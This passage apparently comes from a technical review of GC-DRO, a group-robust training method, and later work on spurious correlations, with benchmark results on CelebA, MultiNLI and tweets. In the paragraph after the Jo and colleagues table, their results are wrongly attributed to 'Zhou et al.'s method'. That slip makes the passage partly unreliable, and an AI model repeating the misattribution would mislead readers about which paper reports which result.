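| Group DRO (greedy) | 56.83 ± 2.94 | 70.52 | 36.24 ± 3.80 | 79.40 |
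| GC-DRO | 57.28 ± 2.71 | 70.26 | 48.42 ± 6.72 | 72.02 |

With clean groups, GC-DRO and group DRO perform about equally well, so the example weights add little. With imperfect groups, group DRO is hardly better than ERM. GC-DRO then beats the greedy version by 37 points on CelebA, 12 on the tweets and 5 on MultiNLI.

GC-DRO improves worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy. Compared with greedy group DRO on the same imperfect groups, its average accuracy is 89.32% instead of 95.81% on CelebA, and 72.02% instead of 79.40% on the tweets. Some loss seems hard to avoid on the tweets, since group DRO with clean groups averages only about 70%. On CelebA, group DRO with clean groups beats GC-DRO with imperfect groups on both measures, reaching 88.19% in the worst group and 92.65% on average.

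The tweet results also vary a lot between runs. The 12-point gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single trained model could score well below the reported 48.42%.

### Where the weight went

To see why GC-DRO did better on MultiNLI, Zhou and colleagues recorded the weight of every training example and averaged the weights within each clean group. GC-DRO gave higher weights to hypotheses that have a negation word but are not contradictions, which count against the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words. Group DRO concentrated on the large group without negation words.

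The group sizes may explain this. About 95% of Group 3 fits the shortcut, so its average loss is probably low even when the model gets the exceptions wrong, and group DRO would not raise its weight. GC-DRO ranks the examples inside Group 3 separately. At the β of 0.2 used for this task, about 19% of them get five times an equal share of the weight, which is more than enough to include all 466 exceptions. In Group 1, which has 93% of the training data, only 1.8% of the examples get five times an equal share.

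Zhou and colleagues also varied α and β one at a time on MultiNLI. With the imperfect groups, neither had much effect on worst-group accuracy. With the clean groups, a smaller α and a larger β tended to work better. A larger β brings the method closer to plain group DRO. The best β therefore depends on how good the groups are, which a user may not know. The main experiments accordingly use a β of 0.5 for every clean partition and between 0.1 and 0.25 for the imperfect ones.

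### A comparison the paper leaves out

These imperfect partitions are easier to fix for group DRO than the experiments suggest. Training labels are always available, so a researcher can split each group by label before training. Doing so turns the three imperfect groups on MultiNLI into exactly the nine clean ones, and the four dialect groups on the tweets into exactly the sixteen clean ones.

The clean-partition columns therefore already contain the results of this fix. On MultiNLI, group DRO with the split gets 75.14% or 77.88%, depending on the algorithm, compared with 75.32% for GC-DRO on the unsplit groups. On the tweets, group DRO gets about 56%, compared with 48.42% for GC-DRO. Much of GC-DRO's advantage in the main results thus comes from running group DRO without the label split. The split would not fully clean up the CelebA groups, but it would put the blond men in their own group,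 because Group 2 has no blond women. Zhou and colleagues don't report a result for that partition.

A further experiment on the tweets is more informative, because splitting by label would not recover the clean groups in this case. Zhou and colleagues ignored the dialect labels, converted each tweet into a vector with Sentence-BERT (a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together), and divided the tweets into eight clusters with K-means. Greedy group DRO over these clusters had a worst-group accuracy of 34.48%, about the same as ERM, while GC-DRO reached 45.06%. GC-DRO's standard deviation was again large, at 6.77 points, and its average accuracy was 70.7%, against 79.62% for group DRO. Still, this is the paper's best evidence that example weights help when the relevant attribute is unknown.

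### Group labels in the validation data

The clustering experiment lacks group information only in the training data, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a setting with no group information. In the main experiments they chose models and settings by worst-group accuracy on the clean groups of the validation set, and they mention no other rule for the clustering experiment. On the tweets, a drop in this accuracy also triggers updates to the example weights, so the clean group labels affect training itself. The comparison between methods is still fair if all of them had this help, but someone without any group labels should expect lower accuracy than the table shows.

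Michel and colleagues had tried to avoid this dependence. Their training runs produce a series of adversaries, each of which weights the validation examples differently. To choose between two models, they compute each model's loss under all of these weightings, discard weightings that differ too much from the original data, and keep the model whose worst loss is lower. This requires no group labels, but it works only as well as the adversaries represent the shifts that matter.

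### The tweets and their labels

Zhou and colleagues' name for the tweet corpus, FDCL18, supports Sap and colleagues' account of where it came from. The letters match the surname initials of Founta, Djouvas, Chatzakou and Leontiadis, the first four names on *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018). They and their coauthors use the same four labels and describe 80,000 tweets. *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2020) lists about 100,000, the size Zhou and colleagues report. Roughly 8,000 of those rows repeat the text of another row because of retweets. Zhou and colleagues' counts add up to 99,996, so they apparently kept the repeats, and some test tweets may also occur in the training data.

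GC-DRO upweights examples with high losses, so the reliability of the labels collected by Founta and colleagues matters. Five crowd workers judged each of the 80,000 tweets. At least four agreed on 55.9% of the tweets, three agreed on 36.6%, and the winning label had only two votes for the other 7.5%. A tweet with a doubtful label is likely to have a high loss however good the model is, and at the β of 0.25 used for the dialect groups, GC-DRO can give it four times an equal share of the weight. This may explain part of the fall in average accuracy on this task.

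## What later robustness research found

Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication of GC-DRO and no study comparing it with a later method. Some researchers cite GC-DRO without testing it. In *Focus on the Common Good*, for example, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) describe its example weights as a way to handle noisy group annotations but do not include it in their experiments. The evidence on its two ideas, that groups may be wrong and that examples within a group need different weights, therefore comes from work on other methods.

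### Training with few or no group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at the same conference as GC-DRO, introduced JTT, a method that doesn't use group labels during training. JTT first trains a model with ERM for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model in which each of these examples counts many times. On CelebA, the misclassified set contained 94.7% of the blond men, who were about ten times as common in it as in the full training data. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ERM and 88.9% for group DRO with full labels. Averaged over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

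JTT gained 34 points over ERM on CelebA, while GC-DRO gained 43 with its imperfect groups. On MultiNLI, both gained between 4 and 5 points. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ, but it suggests that much of GC-DRO's advantage could come from upweighting hard examples, regardless of the groups.

Liu and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, to test how much the choice of examples matters. When they replaced every misclassified example with a random one from the same clean group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This fits the finding that GC-DRO adds little when the groups are clean, because once each group has the right weight, how that weight is divided among its examples hardly matters.

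PG-DRO keeps the groups but makes membership a matter of probability. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on a small set of examples with a known attribute, such as gender, and use it to estimate that attribute for all the training data. If a blond person has a 70% probability of being a man, the photograph counts with weight 0.7 among the blond men and 0.3 among the blond women. The loss of group g becomes

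L_g = Σᵢ Qᵢ(g) · ℓᵢ / Σᵢ Qᵢ(g)

where Qᵢ(g) is the probability that example i belongs to g. The model minimizes the largest of these losses, with a correction for small groups. Using 988 group-labelled photographs, PG-DRO reached 89.4% in the worst CelebA group, against 88.7% for group DRO with labels on all 182,637 training and validation photographs. The difference is within the variation between runs, so a few labels seem to be about as good as many. Someone still has to know which attribute to label.

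*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) needs no group labels, either for training or for choosing a model. It trains a second network that assigns each example a probability of belonging to each group. The two networks take turns, with the classifier reducing the loss in the worst groups and the second network changing the assignments to increase it. On the worst group for MultiNLI's negation shortcut, AGRO reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for ERM and 84.2% for group DRO with known groups. It did less well on CelebA's blond men, with 69.2% compared with 86.8% for group DRO.

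Most of these methods depend heavily on group labels in the validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its result on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. Paranjape and colleagues saw a similar effect with GEORGE, the clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues, whose MultiNLI result rose from 54.3% to 76.0% when they chose the model by its accuracy on the known worst group. The GC-DRO results of Zhou and colleagues may depend just as much on such labels. A small number of labels can be enough, though, as JTT still reached 82.2% on CelebA with 993 labelled validation photographs.

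### Shortcuts that the groups miss

A partition is clean only with respect to the shortcuts someone has identified. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) tested existing methods on several image datasets and concluded that the annotations in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the data. They also object that the validation sets used to choose models rely on assumptions unrealistic in practice.

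Paranjape and colleagues also tested a second MultiNLI shortcut, predicting entailment when the two sentences share many words. Group DRO with groups based on negation improved accuracy on the negation shortcut's worst group by 8 points. On the worst group for word overlap, it scored 43.1%, slightly below ERM's 45.5%, while AGRO scored 51.8%. The "clean" MultiNLI groups in the GC-DRO experiments are also clean only for negation. On CelebA, by contrast, using groups based on gender also raised accuracy on blond people with glasses, from 53.8% to 82.7%. Paranjape and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the groups.

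There is also the opposite problem, that some correlations do no harm. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a change between training and test data cannot by itself separate harmful spurious features from harmless ones. In one experiment they stacked two pictures. The lower one showed a coat or a dress, which the network had to identify, and the upper one matched the label perfectly during training. They then blanked out the upper picture and tested the network again:

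| Upper picture in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | 50.75% |
| Airplane or car | 98.95% |

The network relied entirely on the digits and ignored the vehicles, although both predicted the label equally well. Murali and colleagues attribute this to how difficult each was to classify. On average, the network could classify the digits after 2.2 layers, the clothes after 3.9 and the vehicles after 6.8, so only the digits were easier than the real task of classifying clothes.

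A representation that records either upper picture contains a spurious feature under the 2021 paper's entropy definition. The existence of a correlation therefore does not show whether a model needs protection from it. Group DRO and GC-DRO have an advantage here because their weights depend on the model's losses. If a network ignores a shortcut, examples that contradict the shortcut should not have unusual losses or gain extra weight.

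### When a high loss means a wrong label

When labels are wrong, a group's loss is a poor guide to how much weight the group should get in training. Piratla and colleagues created three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples and flipped a random 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Their linear classifier could not fit the flipped labels, so this group always had the highest loss, and group DRO trained on it alone. Group DRO's worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, which favors the group whose updates most reduce the average loss across all groups.

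GC-DRO might favor mislabelled examples in a similar way, though nobody appears to have tested this. A simple calculation suggests it would. Suppose GC-DRO were training on these three groups with β = 0.25, and the classifier had already learned the true rule. The 90 flipped examples would have the highest losses in their group, and the adversary could give about 70 of them four times an equal share of the weight. The wrong labels' share of the group's weight would then rise from 20% to 64%, whereas group DRO would leave it at 20%. The share might not stay that high, because the classifier would change in response.

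One possible safeguard is to restrict the pattern of the weights, whereas GC-DRO limits only the size of each weight. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) describes bit-rate constrained DRO, a method by Setlur and colleagues that allows only weightings a simple function can produce. Random labelling errors follow no simple pattern, so they should be harder to single out under this restriction.

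The benchmarks also contain labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) corrected the labels of three species, including the western meadowlark, that the Waterbirds dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds. With the corrected labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, more than most of the differences between leading methods on that dataset.

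### Inputs that no weight can supply

Even with better groups and cleaner labels, reweighting methods such as GC-DRO can only change the weights of examples already in the training data. If no blond man in the training data wears glasses, every distribution in GC-DRO's uncertainty set gives blond men with glasses probability zero, so a low worst-case loss does not guarantee good performance on them. Reweighting may still help with such photographs indirectly, by changing which features the network learns from the others.

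Jo and colleagues address this limit. They cite the 2021 paper for imperfect partitions but study a different problem, in which the group labels are correct and the few training examples in a small group do not represent it well. Their adversary chooses the group weights and can also shift the distribution inside each group:

Q = { Σ_g q(g) · P′_g : W∞(P′_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group g }

Here P_g is the training distribution of group g and P′_g is the shifted version. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. W∞ limits the longest move instead of the average one. Because probability can move to new places, the set can include inputs that never occurred in training.

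Jo and colleagues measure distance between activations in the network's last hidden layer and don't allow the label to change. They set each group's limit, ε_g, to ε/√n_g, so smaller groups get larger limits. On CelebA, the limit for the 1,387 blond men is about seven times the limit for the 71,629 dark-haired women.

At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's activations in the direction that increases the loss, pulls them back if they go farther than ε_g, and updates the group weights and then the model. Some of these activations may not correspond to any possible photograph, so the method minimizes an upper bound on the worst case, which may be more pessimistic than necessary.

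To test it, they removed all blond men with glasses from the CelebA training data and included no other blond men in the test data. They compared their method with group DRO and three other methods that use group labels. LISA mixes pairs of training examples, deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on balanced data, and PDE starts from a balanced subset and adds the remaining data in stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

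| Method | Ordinary CelebA | Glasses only at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 |
| LISA | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 60.6 ± 1.1 |
| DFR | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 50.3 ± 3.5 |
| PDE | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 11.2 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

On ordinary CelebA, Zhou et al.'s method and group DRO perform about equally well. On blond men with glasses, their method leads by 12 points, although its accuracy is 18 points lower than on ordinary CelebA. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so this test group is probably small. The lead is smaller on Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Their method scores 93.7% there, and group DRO scores 91.7%.

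The baselines do not include GC-DRO, though it should share the weakness that the experiment shows. Every method in the table used the correct groups, so the experiment does not show how well Jo and colleagues' method would work with an imperfect partition.

Another option is to create new training examples. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, infer which examples belong to a minority group and blend them with other examples. They report 77.7% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI without group labels, compared with 76.6% for group DRO, which uses them. However, blending is unlikely to produce a feature that the original examples lack, such as glasses when two faces without them are mixed.

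### Group DRO and its current rivals

Group DRO is still competitive on the standard benchmarks, and PDE leads it by less than two points on ordinary CelebA. Simpler methods are competitive too. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), discarding data until the groups were equally large gave 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 86.9% for group DRO. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic online comments, it gave 71.8%, compared with 69.9% for group DRO.

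Group DRO compared less favorably with ERM on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. Piratla and colleagues found that it did worse than ERM in four of five evaluations, although most of the differences were no larger than the standard deviations. The exception was CivilComments, where group DRO scored 70.0% and ERM scored 56.0%. CivilComments was also the only one of the four datasets whose groups combined an attribute with the label, which again suggests that the choice of groups matters a great deal.

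In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the methods that did best on one spurious-correlation benchmark often did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method based on its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO on image tasks with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Methods based on explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the model's decision flips, then adds such images to the training data. Like Jo and colleagues' method, it goes beyond the observed examples. The comparison may understate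 how well group DRO performs, because Delzer and Bender used it to correct an already biased model instead of training with it from the start.

The validation data had the same skew as the training data, and it contained too few minority examples to choose models and settings reliably. GC-DRO would probably have the same difficulty, since its users have to choose both α and β.
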